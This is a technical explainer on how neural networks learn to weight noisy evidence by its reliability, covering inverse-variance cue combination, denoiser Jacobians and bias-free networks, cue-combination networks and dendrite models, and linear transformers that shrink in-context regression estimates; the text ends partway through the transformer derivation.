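# How deep networks learn to weigh evidence by its reliability, and how far this can be explained

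## What it means for a network to weigh evidence by its reliability

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets through repeated small corrections on example data. The parameters are fixed after training, but in many networks the internal filters, or the weighting that each part of the input receives, still change from one input to the next, so that clean evidence affects the output more than noisy evidence does. Researchers study this behaviour in networks that remove noise from photographs, small networks that merge two measurements of one quantity, and language models given sources that contradict each other.

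At least in simple cases, we can compare the network's weighting with an ideal one derived from statistics. Explaining how the network weighs evidence is harder, because its designers choose the architecture and training data but nobody writes the rule that sets the weighting. Researchers have to work out that rule from the trained network's parameters or behaviour.

### Two readings of one quantity

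Cue combination means estimating one quantity from two or more noisy measurements of it. Suppose two thermometers in the same room read 10 and 14 degrees. Their owner knows from long use that neither reads too high or too low on average, that their errors are unrelated, and that the errors have variances (average squared sizes) of 1 and 4, respectively. Reliability is the inverse of the variance, so the thermometers' reliabilities are 1 and 0.25.

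Call the readings x₁ and x₂ and the variances v₁ and v₂. Give x₁ the weighting w and x₂ the weighting 1 − w; the two sum to one so that the estimate comes out right on average. Because the errors are unrelated, the error of the estimate wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ has variance

w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂.

The derivative with respect to w is 2wv₁ − 2(1 − w)v₂, and it reaches zero at

w = v₂/(v₁ + v₂) = (1/v₁)/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂).

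Each reading therefore counts in proportion to its reliability. The thermometers get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8 degrees. Its variance is 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8, which is lower than the better thermometer's variance of 1. A plain average gives 12 degrees with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better thermometer alone. The reliability of the weighted estimate is the sum of the two readings' reliabilities, 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which is the inverse of 0.8.

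The weights don't depend on how far apart the readings are. If the second thermometer had read 40, the estimate would be 16 and the formula would still give a variance of 0.8. Ignoring the gap is correct only if the assumed variances are correct. In practice, a gap of 30 degrees suggests a broken thermometer, and a system that has to work out reliabilities for itself can use the gap as evidence.

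### Prior knowledge as a second reading

The same rule covers a single noisy reading, provided that something is known about the quantity beforehand. Let a signal c vary from case to case around zero, with average square P (its power), and let the reading be y = c + noise, where the noise has variance σ². Before any reading, the best guess at c is zero, and that guess has an error variance of P. Treat it as a second cue which reads 0 with variance P. Inverse-variance weighting then gives y the weighting

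(1/σ²)/(1/σ² + 1/P) = P/(P + σ²).

The other cue is zero and adds nothing to the sum, so the estimate is y times this number, called the shrinkage factor. With P = 4 and σ² = 1, the factor is 0.8, and a reading of 5 becomes 4. With σ² = 36, it is 0.1, and a reading of 5 becomes 0.5. If signal and noise both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, no other rule has a smaller average squared error. For other distributions, the factor is still the best constant multiplier.

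A denoiser, a network trained to recover a clean signal from a noisy copy, can apply the rule many times. One can write an image as a sum of patterns, each present in some amount, and shrink each amount by its own factor. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, derive the best factors for a given image. If the clean component along a pattern is c and the noise has standard deviation σ, multiplying the noisy component by λ removes (1 − λ)c of the signal and keeps λ times the noise. The expected squared error is (1 − λ)²c² + λ²σ², which is smallest when λ = c²/(c² + σ²). With σ = 1, a component of 3 gets a factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.9, whereas the error would be 1 if it were left unchanged and 9 if it were deleted. A component of 0.5 gets a factor of 0.2 and an error of 0.2, compared with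 1 if left unchanged and 0.25 if deleted.

The formula has the same form as before, except that the square of a single component (c²) replaces an average over many signals (P). But c is what the denoiser has to estimate, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues treat this as the performance of an "oracle", a bound that no working denoiser can reach. A real denoiser has to estimate its factors from the noisy input. One classical method compares the square of each noisy component with a threshold proportional to σ², and its error falls almost as fast as the oracle's as the noise decreases.

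### Fixed and adaptive weightings

The two thermometers might instead swap reliability, with variances of 1 and 4 on half of all days and 4 and 1 on the other half. The best fixed weighting, learned once for average conditions, gives each thermometer a weight of 0.5 and has an error variance of 1.25 every day. An adaptive weighting, recomputed each day, gives 0.8 to the more reliable thermometer and has an error variance of 0.8. Training that lowers squared error therefore favours the adaptive rule, provided that the input contains some information about which thermometer is more reliable that day.

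That trace is sometimes an explicit noise level, supplied as an extra input, and sometimes comes with the reading itself. *Learning Bayes-optimal dendritic opinion pooling* (Jordan, Sacramento and colleagues, 2022) proposes that single neurons in the cortex work in the second way. In the model, each branch of a neuron has a voltage, which represents an estimate, and a conductance (the ease with which current flows), which represents the estimate's reliability. Current flowing between the branches and the cell body pulls the cell's voltage towards an average in which branches with higher conductance count for more. A resting voltage with a small conductance of its own acts as the prior. The conductance of a synapse is its strength multiplied by the firing rate of the incoming signal, so the weighting can change from moment to moment while the strength stays constant. The proposal is a theory,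 which the paper supports with simulations and published recordings from mouse cortex, but it shows that the rule can be implemented with a simple mechanism.

In other cases, such as a single grainy photograph, the information can come only from the noisy data. The classical Wiener filter averages each pixel with its neighbours, over a wider area when the noise is stronger. It uses the same weights across the whole image, so it blurs fine detail. Its output is Wy, where y is the list of noisy pixels and W is a fixed table of weights. *Denoising* (Milanfar and Delbracio, 2024) describes a large family of filters with output W(y)y instead. A nonlinear step computes the weights from the noisy image, and a linear step uses them to average the pixels.

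A row of three pixels shows the two steps. One filter in the family scores the similarity of pixels i and j as exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²/α) and divides by the total, so that the weightings sum to one. If the pixels are 10, 11 and 20 and α = 4, the similarities for the first output pixel are 1, 0.78 and practically 0. These give weightings of 0.56, 0.44 and 0 and an output of 10.4. Equal weightings would have given 13.7 and blurred the edge. If the last pixel is 12 instead, the weightings become 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17, and the output 10.7. The pixel at 20 has a large error as a measurement of the first pixel's clean value because it probably belongs to a different object, even if it contains no more sensor noise than its neighbours.

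Engineers sometimes deliberately stop recomputing W, which turns such a filter into a fixed one. *On Plug-and-Play Regularization using Linear Denoisers* (2021) restores an image by repeated denoising. It updates W for about the first ten rounds and then freezes it, because the filter is then linear and convergence is easier to analyse. *Scene-Adapted Plug-and-Play Algorithm with Guaranteed Convergence* (2018) uses a constant matrix instead of one that depends on the noisy pixels.

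### The Jacobian

The programmer can print out W(y) in these hand-built filters, but no line of code in a deep network computes it. The usual substitute is the Jacobian J(y), the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, taken at one input y. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂yⱼ, the rate at which output i changes when only input j changes. For images of 80 × 80 pixels, J(y) has 6,400 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 41 million entries, and each image has its own matrix. *Regularization by Denoising* (2018) measures the Jacobian directly by raising and lowering one pixel by 0.001 and dividing the difference between the two outputs by 0.002.

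For a small change h in the input,

f(y + h) ≈ f(y) + J(y)h.

In local linear analysis, researchers try to explain a network's behaviour at one input by studying its Jacobian there. They plot a row of the matrix as a picture, which shows how sensitive one output pixel is to each input pixel, or they compute eigenvectors, the patterns that the matrix only rescales. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) applies this method to the denoisers inside image generators and reports larger eigenvalues in the better-performing models.

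It is tempting to read a row of the Jacobian as the weighting behind an output. But a derivative measures what would happen if the input were slightly different, and a weighting measures how much the input counted as it stood. These can be different numbers. Consider a denoiser for a single value:

f(y) = y³/(y² + 1) = [y²/(y² + 1)] × y.

The bracket is the shrinkage rule with σ² = 1 and the square of the noisy reading in place of the signal power. At y = 1 it equals 0.5, so the denoiser halves its input. The denoiser's slope is (y⁴ + 3y²)/(y² + 1)², which equals 1 at y = 1. Someone who mistook the slope for the weighting would conclude that the denoiser does not shrink this input.

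| Reading y | Output f(y) | Factor applied to y | Slope at y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 9.90 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The discrepancy comes from the product rule. If the factor is a(y), the slope of a(y)y is a(y) + a′(y)y, where the second term reflects how the factor changes with the reading. At y = 1 each term contributes 0.5. Beyond y = 1 the slope exceeds one, although the denoiser never amplifies a reading. *Regularization by Denoising* gives the general formula in many dimensions for any filter of the form W(y)y. Each entry of the Jacobian equals the matching entry of W plus a sum of terms for the change in W. These extra terms come from adaptivity and vanish when the weighting is fixed.

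The slope and the factor can differ even for the best possible denoiser, and the error can go the other way. Let the clean value be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the noise be Gaussian with σ = 1. The best possible estimate is then tanh(y). A reading of 2 gives an estimate of 0.96, a factor of 0.48, but the slope there is only 0.07. Kadkhodaie and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, the Jacobian of the best possible denoiser (here the slope) equals the covariance of the clean signal given the noisy one, divided by σ². A reading of 2 makes it almost certain that the clean value is +1, so the covariance is small, and so is the slope. When signal and noise are both Gaussian, the slope and the factor both equal P/(P + σ²).

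### Networks without additive constants

For one important class of networks the Jacobian does reproduce the output exactly. Suppose that scaling the input by any positive number a scales the output equally, f(ay) = af(y). Differentiate both sides with respect to a, then set a = 1. The result is

J(y)y = f(y),

an identity due to Euler, which Romano, Elad and Milanfar (2016), in *The Little Engine that Could*, applied to image denoisers. The example above fails the condition: f(2) = 1.6, while 2f(1) = 1. Its noise variance of 1 stays put when the reading doubles.

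*Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2019) builds the condition into the architecture. The networks alternate linear filters with rectifiers, units that pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For a given input y, each rectifier is either on or off, so the whole network reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications and additions. It can then be written as f(y) = A(y)y + b(y), where A(y) is the Jacobian and b(y) collects the effect of the additive constants, called biases. A bias-free network has no biases, so b(y) is zero.

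A small example is the two-rectifier network f = r(y₁ − y₂) + 0.5 r(y₂), where r(z) is z when z is positive and zero otherwise. At the input (3, 1), both rectifiers are on, the Jacobian is (1, −0.5), and the output is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. At (1, 3), only the second is on, the Jacobian is (0, 0.5), and the output is 1.5. The parameters are the same in both cases, but the weighting differs because different rectifiers are on. As long as the same rectifiers stay on, the weighting is constant and the extra terms are zero. Adding a constant of 1 inside the first rectifier raises the output at (3, 1) to 3.5 but leaves the Jacobian unchanged, so the Jacobian times the input still gives only 2.5.

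Romano and colleagues scaled an image by 1 per cent, found that the outputs of five well-known denoisers scaled almost exactly with it, and took the condition as met. *Regularization by Denoising* repeated the scaling test on small image patches with similar results, then directly compared J(y)y with f(y), which are equal when the identity holds. For DnCNN, a standard convolutional denoiser with additive constants, the squared mismatch was 1.8 per cent of the squared size of the output, or about 13 per cent without squaring. For BM3D, an older method that groups similar patches, the identity failed completely. The direct comparison is the better test because the scaling test multiplies any mismatch by the small fraction by which the input changes, so a sizeable failure looks negligible.

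The identity can also hold in networks that contain more than rectifiers. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, put a wrapper around an existing denoiser. The wrapper subtracts the input's mean, divides by its standard deviation, runs the denoiser, and then reverses the division and subtraction. The wrapped network obeys the scaling condition whatever denoiser is inside, including a transformer, whose attention layers would otherwise break it. Each row of the Jacobian also sums to one, as the weights of an average should.

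However, Euler's identity guarantees only the total, not the share that each input gets. If the earlier denoiser takes a measured noise level s as a second input, so that f(y, s) = y³/(y² + s²), doubling both inputs now doubles the output. At y = s = 1, the output is 0.5 and the Jacobian is (1, −0.5), so the identity holds: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But it is more natural to describe this denoiser as multiplying y by 0.5 and using s only to choose the multiplier, which gives the same output with the weighting (0.5, 0). A bias-free rectifier network that closely imitated this function, including its slopes, would have a Jacobian near (1, −0.5). Its layers would multiply the input by exactly this Jacobian, but the Jacobian would still mix the choice of the multiplier with its use.

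### Three questions about one network

We can ask three questions about any network that adapts in this way: which weighting it applies to a given input, how it computes that weighting from the input, and why training led to that computation. For a hand-built filter, we can answer the first two by reading the program, since its linear step applies the weighting and its nonlinear step computes it. For a trained bias-free network, we can use the Jacobian to answer only the first, in the sense just described, because it shows the final state of the switches but not what set them.

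Two toy networks illustrate the gap. One always gives the left thermometer a weight of 0.8. The other gives 0.8 to whichever thermometer reads lower, because the noisier instrument happened to read higher in its training data. When the left thermometer reads 10 and the right reads 14, both networks have the Jacobian (0.8, 0.2), output 10.8 and match the ideal rule, though neither has measured any noise. If the readings are swapped, the first network outputs 13.2 and the second still outputs 10.8. Comparing Jacobians at many inputs would reveal this difference. But even a complete set of Jacobians determines only the function from input to output (up to a constant), and networks with different internal steps can compute the same function. There is also a practical limit, as Mohan and colleagues call their interpretations "very local" because a small change in the image flips some switches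 and changes the matrix.

Knowing a network's internal steps would still not explain how training produced them. Inverse-variance weighting minimises squared error, which explains why a network using it scores well, but not how a series of small corrections led there from random parameters, or why training arrived at one way of estimating the noise when others would have worked. Such explanations exist for very simple systems. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives formulas for how the parameters of linear denoisers change during training, but at a given noise level a linear denoiser applies the same filter to every image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe in detail the Jacobians of rectifier networks whose filters do adapt. They infer that the adaptation to each image's shapes must come from the interaction of convolutions with rectifiers, but leave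 open precisely how.

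## Small networks trained to combine two noisy cues

When two cues are independent and their variances are known, the correct rule is to weight each cue by the inverse of its variance, so researchers can check a trained network against this rule. Orhan and Ma (2017) did so in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, mostly using networks with a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output). Earlier models of cue combination in the brain relied on operations that their designers chose by hand for each task, or on training signals that contained probabilities. Orhan and Ma trained ordinary networks on correct answers alone and tested whether they still learned to weight cues by reliability.

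### The networks and the seven tasks

In the cue-combination task, the network's input is the activity of two groups of 50 simulated neurons that respond to the same quantity. Each neuron fires the most spikes (electrical pulses) on average when the quantity is near the neuron's preferred value, and the average falls off along a bell curve on either side. The number of spikes varies randomly around the average, with a variance equal to the average (Poisson noise). Orhan and Ma set the reliability of each group on each trial by multiplying all its averages by one number, the gain. The network does not receive the gain as a separate input.

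The 100 spike counts go to a hidden layer of 200 rectifiers, and a weighted sum of their outputs gives the estimate. After every 100 trials, the training procedure compares the estimates with the true values and adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error. The feedback never contains a variance or a probability. Networks of the same kind learned six other tasks, with minor changes to the inputs and outputs. Kalman filtering requires memory, so its network also had connections from the hidden layer back to itself.

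| Task | What the network reports | Gains in restricted training | Gains in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | One quantity, from two groups | Both 0.25 or both 1.25 | All 25 pairs of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 |
| Coordinate transformation | The sum of two quantities | Both 0.25 or both 1.25 | The same 25 pairs |
| Kalman filtering | The current value of a drifting quantity | 0.3 or 3 at each step | Anything from 0.3 to 3 |
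| Binary categorisation | Which of two overlapping classes an orientation belongs to | 4.2 | Six values from 0.37 to 4 |
| Causal inference | Whether two cues have the same source | Both 0.5 or both 2.5 | All 25 pairs of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 |
| Stimulus demixing | Which of four sources, such as odours, are in a mixture | All concentrations 2 or all 9 | Each concentration anywhere from 2 to 9 |
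| Visual search | Whether a target is among four items | All 0.5 or all 3 | Each item 0.5 or 3 |

For tasks with a numerical answer, Orhan and Ma measured how far the network's typical error (its root mean squared error) exceeded that of the ideal estimate. For the other tasks, they measured how much of the available information about the right class the network lost. Given enough hidden units and training, the networks met their target of a shortfall of at most 10 per cent, or 15 per cent in visual search. Networks with restricted training also generalised well to the gains in the last column.

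A rule that ignores reliability did much worse. In cue combination, this rule made an optimal estimate from each group and then averaged the two equally. Coordinate transformation is an exception among the seven tasks. Its ideal sum does not depend on the reliabilities, so success there is not evidence of reliability weighting. Orhan and Ma also left the hidden layer at random settings and trained only the output layer. The typical error in cue combination was then more than twice the ideal, so random features are a poor substitute for a trained hidden layer of the same size.

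### How the spike count carries reliability

When a group of neurons fires n spikes on one trial, each spike can be treated as a rough reading of the quantity, equal to the preferred value of the neuron that fired it. If the bell curves have variance 20, each reading has an error variance of 20, and the average of n readings has an error variance of 20/n. A higher gain produces more spikes and therefore a more reliable average.

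Let the first group fire 20 spikes whose preferred values average 10, and let the second fire 5 spikes that average 14. The two estimates have variances of 20/20 = 1 and 20/5 = 4, the same as the two thermometers. To combine them, one can simply pool the spikes:

(20 × 10 + 5 × 14)/25 = 10.8.

This is the inverse-variance answer, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, although no step worked out the reliability of either group. The first group counts four times as much because it contributes four times as many spikes. In general, if neuron j in each group has preferred value φⱼ, and r₁ⱼ and r₂ⱼ are the spike counts, the estimate is

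ŝ = Σ φⱼ(r₁ⱼ + r₂ⱼ) / Σ (r₁ⱼ + r₂ⱼ).

The formula is exact only when every value of the quantity is equally likely beforehand. Orhan and Ma used so few spikes in their main experiments that prior knowledge mattered, and they computed the ideal answers numerically. They used the formula to show what kind of calculation the network has to approximate.

The hard part for the network is the division. If both groups fire twice as many spikes in the same pattern, the estimate should stay at 10.8. A network without biases (additive constants) would double its output to 21.6. Orhan and Ma's networks have biases, so they can avoid this.

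The Jacobian is also harder to interpret here than in a bias-free denoiser. The derivative of ŝ with respect to one neuron's spike count is (φⱼ − ŝ)/n, where n is now the total number of spikes. For a neuron with preferred value 14, this is (14 − 10.8)/25 = 0.128 in both groups. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 do not appear in the row, and multiplying the Jacobian by the input gives zero instead of 10.8. To recover the weighting, one has to shift a group's whole pattern of activity. Moving all 20 spikes of the first group up by one unit raises the estimate by 0.8. So even in this simple case, local linear analysis recovers the weights only if one already knows how the input represents the quantity.

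### How rectifiers cope with a changing gain

Orhan and Ma worked out how a layer of rectifiers in these networks can keep its average output steady when the gain changes, even though no unit divides one number by another. They treated the summed input to a hidden unit as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean gμ + m and variance g²σ² + s², where g is the gain, μ and σ describe the input from the spikes, and m and s describe the additive constants. Searching over these settings, they found that the average output after rectification depends least on g when μ is negative and m is positive. The units are then on by default, and stronger input tends to switch them off.

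With μ = −0.7, σ = 1 and m = s = 1.5, about 67 per cent of the units are on at a gain of 1, and their average output is 1.8. At a gain of 4, only 38 per cent are on, but their average output is 3.0 because the inputs are more spread out. The average over all units hardly changes, from 1.2 to 1.1, but the gain still affects the layer by determining how many units are on.

The trained networks fit this account. In the network trained on coordinate transformation, most parameters from the input to the hidden layer were negative, and the additive constants were positive on average. The hidden layer's sparsity, meaning how far a few strong responses dominate it, correlated with the input activity at 0.81, while its average response did not correlate significantly with that activity. In causal inference, where the ideal output does depend strongly on the gain, the average response rose with the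 gain.

Orhan and Ma also tested whether the hidden layer keeps enough information about reliability for later use. They froze the hidden layer of a network trained on two cues, connected it to a new network together with a third cue, and trained the rest. To weight the third cue correctly, the new network needs information about the combined reliability of the first two. Its performance was close to ideal, although the first stage of training had given no feedback about reliability.

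This partly explains how the networks compute the weighting, but the theory describes the average behaviour of a layer and does not identify which units together approximate the division. The sparse code also depends on the network's last step. When Orhan and Ma replaced the plain weighted sum at the output with one divided by the total hidden activity, the network encoded reliability in the average response instead. In their review of the field, *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, Ghosh and Butler (2026) warn that networks with different architectures, training data or even random starting points may learn different solutions. They recommend reporting how often, and under what conditions, a network reproduces a behaviour. Orhan and Ma averaged their main scores over ten runs, but runs with similar scores could still differ in their internal steps.

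### Fifty examples

The strongest test of generalisation used higher gains, at which the ideal rule is close to a simple weighted average. Orhan and Ma trained a cue-combination network on only 50 examples. The gains were either both 5 or both 25, and the two groups always signalled the same value. They then tested it on all 25 pairs of the gains 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, including trials on which the groups signalled different values. On those trials the weighting can be read off from the output. If the ideal estimates from the separate groups are ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ and the network outputs ŝ, then the weight on the first group is

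w = (ŝ − ŝ₂)/(ŝ₁ − ŝ₂).

If the two estimates are 10 and 14 and the network outputs 10.8, its weight on the first estimate, w, is (10.8 − 14)/(10 − 14) = 0.8. The network's typical error was 10.9 per cent above the ideal. As the ratio of the gains goes from 1:5 to 5:1, the ideal weight on the first group rises from about 0.17 to 0.83, and the network's weighting shifted in the same direction.

The result is surprising because both groups had the same gain in every training example, so a fixed weight of 0.5 on each would have done almost as well. Orhan and Ma offer two explanations. One is that the ideal answer does not change when both gains are multiplied by the same number, so what the network learns from examples at 5 and 25 also applies at 15. The other is the network's inductive bias, its tendency to extend what it has learned in some ways and not others, which they say depends on the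 details of the architecture.

The shared-gain argument covers the pair (15, 15) but not (5, 25), so the explanation depends mostly on the inductive bias, which the paper does not analyse further. Symmetry is one plausible source of this bias. During training, two neurons with the same preferred value are interchangeable even if they belong to different groups, so training should push their parameters towards similar values. If their parameters are the same, the network's output depends only on the pooled spikes, and pooling gives the correct weighting at unequal gains too. Averaging the groups equally would require a separate division for each group, which is a more complicated function. One could test this conjecture by comparing the parameters of matching neurons across groups.

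The network's success on the training task needs less explanation, since a large enough rectifier network can approximate the ideal estimate. Orhan and Ma point out that this fact does not predict success for small networks trained on few examples. They attribute that success to the tasks, whose solutions are smooth functions of a few weighted sums of the inputs.

### A learning rule for dendrites

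In the single-neuron model of Jordan and colleagues, the course of training is easier to follow. The model's equations already average the branches by conductance, so training only has to set the strengths of the synapses. Each branch has excitatory synapses, which pull the cell's voltage up towards 0 millivolts, and inhibitory ones, which pull it down towards −85. During training the cell receives a target voltage u*. Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues (2020), in *Conductance-based dendrites perform reliability-weighted opinion pooling*, give the simplest form of the rule, in which the strength W of a synapse changes by

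ΔW = η r [(u* − u)(E − u) + ½(1/g − (u* − u)²)].

Here u is the average voltage that the current inputs produce, E is the voltage this synapse pulls the cell towards, r is the firing rate of its input, g is the cell's total conductance and η is a small step size.

The first term corrects the voltage. If the target is −50 and u is −60, E − u is positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones, so excitation gets stronger and inhibition weaker. The second term has the same sign for both types. It compares the squared error with 1/g, the variance implied by the cell's conductance. All active synapses weaken when the squared error is larger than 1/g, which lowers the conductance, and strengthen when it is smaller. On average, the changes stop when 1/g equals the mean squared error, so the cell's conductance then matches the reliability of its estimate.

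A simplified calculation shows why the branches end up with different strengths. Let the target follow a true rate r, and let the two branches receive r₁ = r + n₁ and r₂ = r + n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are independent noises with variances v₁ and v₂. If the noise is small, the voltage changes by roughly a₁ for each unit of r₁ and a₂ for each unit of r₂. The error, target minus voltage, then contains −a₁n₁ and −a₂n₂. According to the first term, a branch's strengths stop changing when the product of the error and the branch's input averages zero. The noise contributes −a₁v₁ to this average in the first branch and −a₂v₂ in the second. The rest of the average is the same for both, so both can be zero only if

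a₁v₁ = a₂v₂.

In other words, whenever noise makes a branch's rate too high, it also pushes the voltage past the target, and the correction falls most heavily on the synapses that were active. A noisier branch suffers more of these corrections and loses influence. In the model, aᵢ equals Wᵢ(Eᵢ − u)/g, where Wᵢ is the total strength of branch i and Eᵢ is the voltage favoured by its mix of excitation and inhibition. Both branches learn the same target and settle on the same mix, so E₁ = E₂ and

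W₁/W₂ = v₂/v₁.

With variances of 1 and 4, the branches end up with 0.8 and 0.2 of the total strength.

Jordan and colleagues reach the same ratio by a longer proof that compares the whole distribution of voltages with the target distribution. The proof assumes two branches, small noise and the same mix of excitation and inhibition in both. In their simulations, branches that began with equal strength converged to the predicted shares over a wide range of noise levels. They say the second term of the rule assigns reliabilities, but in the simplified calculation the first term already fixes the ratio, and the second sets the overall scale. In *Conductance-based dendrites perform Bayes-optimal cue integration*, the peer-reviewed version of the model, Jordan, Sacramento and colleagues (2024) also state that a branch's total strength is proportional to the inverse variance. The 2022 version had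 called the two approximately equal.

They tested the rule on a task adapted from an experiment with rats, in which two model neurons judge whether a grating is tilted by more than 45 degrees. The noise has a standard deviation of 13.5 degrees in the visual cue and 28.5 degrees in the tactile cue. The ideal weight on vision is therefore 0.82, which gives a combined error of 12.2 degrees. Equal weighting gives an error of 15.8 degrees, which is worse than using vision alone. After 400,000 training trials, the model classified as accurately as the ideal observer and more accurately than equal weighting.

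In that task, however, the noise levels never changed, so a fixed weighting was enough. The learned strengths store how reliable each branch was on average during training. If the better cue became noisy without any change in its firing rate, the model would keep giving it more weight until further training changed the strengths. The weighting does follow the firing rate from trial to trial, but this helps only if reliable cues produce stronger activity, as in the gain code that Orhan and Ma used.

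All three questions thus have answers for the dendrite model. The conductances give the weighting, current flow computes it, and the learning rule explains how the stored part arose. But the first two answers are known because the designers wrote the averaging into the equations, whereas Orhan and Ma's networks had to learn it. For those networks, the tests with conflicting cues establish which weighting they apply, the sparsity analysis partly explains how they compute it, and why training produced this computation remains mostly unknown.

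### Reliability without a gain code

In the inputs most networks receive, stronger activity does not simply mean more reliable evidence. Orhan and Ma trained networks on a code in which the total activity is on average the same at every reliability. When the cue is good, most spikes come from neurons that prefer values near the true one, and when it is poor, more of them come from a uniform background. The network therefore has to judge reliability from how the activity is spread across neurons. In another code, based on neurons that respond to speed, lower contrast changed both the strength of the response and the preferred speeds. Networks trained on either code still combined two cues almost optimally.

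Networks can therefore learn to weight cues by reliability without a gain code, but the explanations above depend on one. The sparsity analysis assumes that reliability multiplies the activity, and pooling the spikes would give a poor cue with a uniform background as much weight as a good one. In these tests, every input also still contained evidence about reliability, in a format that stayed the same throughout training.

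More recent experiments give networks other kinds of evidence about which cues to trust. *Setting up for failure* (2025) trained a network to estimate the locations of a sound and a visual signal that may or may not share a source. Its outputs closely matched those of an ideal observer. It combined the cues according to reliability when they were close together, and increasingly treated them as separate as they moved apart. It could therefore use the gap between the two readings, which the basic formula ignores. Ghosh and Butler describe a task by Anil and colleagues (2025) in which a simulated predator tracks prey that gives off signals only in short bursts. Networks with a memory could detect the bursts from the timing of the signals, which showed which moments to trust. They did significantly better than networks that estimated the motion at each moment and added up the results. Finding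 the exact ideal solution for this task takes too much computation, so nobody can check the networks' weighting against it the way Orhan and Ma did.

Large pretrained models can estimate accurately from one cue and still weight two cues poorly. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), GPT-5 Mini estimated distances in a maze almost perfectly from text, but when it also received an image, it gave the less accurate image too much influence.

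## A linear transformer that adjusts to the noise in its prompt

Orhan and Ma could only partly work out how their networks approximate division. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) studies a network simple enough that we can write out the calculation in each layer. The network estimates a linear relation from noisy examples, and the noise level differs from one set of examples to the next.

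### Regression inside a prompt

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the input, without changing the network's parameters. Suppose the input, or prompt, contains the pairs (1, 2.1), (2, 3.9) and (−1, −2.2), followed by the number 3. The second number in each pair is roughly twice the first, a slope of about 2, so the number paired with 3 should be about 6. A network trained on many prompts, each with a different slope, can learn to answer correctly for slopes that never came up in training. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) proposed studying in-context learning with tasks of this kind.

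In the version that Vladymyrov and colleagues used, each input x is a list of 10 numbers. Each prompt has its own list β of 10 coefficients and contains 20 examples of the form

y = β·x + noise,

where β·x is the sum of the ten products. The inputs and coefficients come from Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise has standard deviation σ, which is the same for all 20 examples in a prompt but varies between prompts. The network has to predict β·x for one further input, the query, and only the examples contain any information about σ.

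### How far to shrink the answer

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared residuals, the gaps between the y values and the fitted ones. Without noise it recovers β exactly. With noise, the fitted coefficients are on average too far from zero, and shrinking them reduces the error. If σ is known, the best estimate is ridge regression, which minimises

Σ(yᵢ − β·xᵢ)² + σ²|β|²,

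where |β|² is the sum of the squared coefficients. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives this estimate as the average of all possible β, weighted by how probable each one is given the examples.

Let S = Σxᵢxᵢᵀ, a 10 × 10 matrix that records how the inputs vary together, and let b = Σyᵢxᵢ. Setting the derivatives to zero gives (S + σ²I)⁻¹b for ridge regression and S⁻¹b for least squares, where I is the identity matrix. With n examples whose inputs are independent and have variance 1, S is roughly nI. The two estimates are then b/(n + σ²) and b/n, so ridge regression multiplies the least-squares answer by

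n/(n + σ²).

This is the shrinkage factor P/(P + noise variance) again. Each coefficient has average square P = 1, and an estimate of it from n examples has noise variance σ²/n. With 20 examples, the factor is 0.95 at σ = 1 and 0.69 at σ = 3.

At σ = 3, using the factor for σ = 1 instead of the right one raises the expected squared error from 3.1 to 4.1. At σ = 1, using the factor for σ = 3 raises it from 0.48 to 1.20. If half the prompts have each noise level, the best single factor is 0.8, and its expected squared error is on average 0.21 higher than using the right factor for each prompt.

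The approximation S ≈ nI is rough for 20 examples in 10 dimensions. A standard formula for large random matrices puts the eigenvalues of S between about 1.7 and 58. At σ = 3, exact ridge regression therefore multiplies different directions by factors from about 0.16 to 0.87, which the single factor summarizes.

### Four numbers per layer

A transformer is a network that processes a list of items, called tokens, with attention layers. An attention layer adds to each token a weighted sum of the others. Most transformers pass the weightings through a softmax, a function that makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention leaves this step out. Vladymyrov and colleagues also removed every other kind of layer, so that each layer performs only the update

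eᵢ ← eᵢ + Σⱼ(eⱼᵀQeᵢ)Peⱼ.

Each token eᵢ is a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), and P and Q are matrices of trained parameters. The query enters as (x, 0) and does not influence the other tokens. The prediction is the query's second entry after the last layer, with the sign reversed.

The update multiplies three tokens together, so the network is far from linear in the examples. Doubling every number in the prompt does not double the output, so Euler's identity fails even though the network has no additive constants. But Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that the prediction is exactly linear in the query at every layer, so its derivative with respect to the query is the network's estimate of β at that layer. Local linear analysis therefore shows how much the network has shrunk the coefficients for a given prompt, but not how it computed that amount.

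To find that out, they simplified the parameters. The ten entries of x are statistically interchangeable, so a natural restriction is to make P and Q diagonal, with one number for all x entries and another for y. With λ = Σyᵢ², each layer then reduces to

xᵢ ← xᵢ + ω_xx Sxᵢ + ω_xy yᵢb

yᵢ ← yᵢ + ω_yx b·xᵢ + ω_yy λyᵢ.

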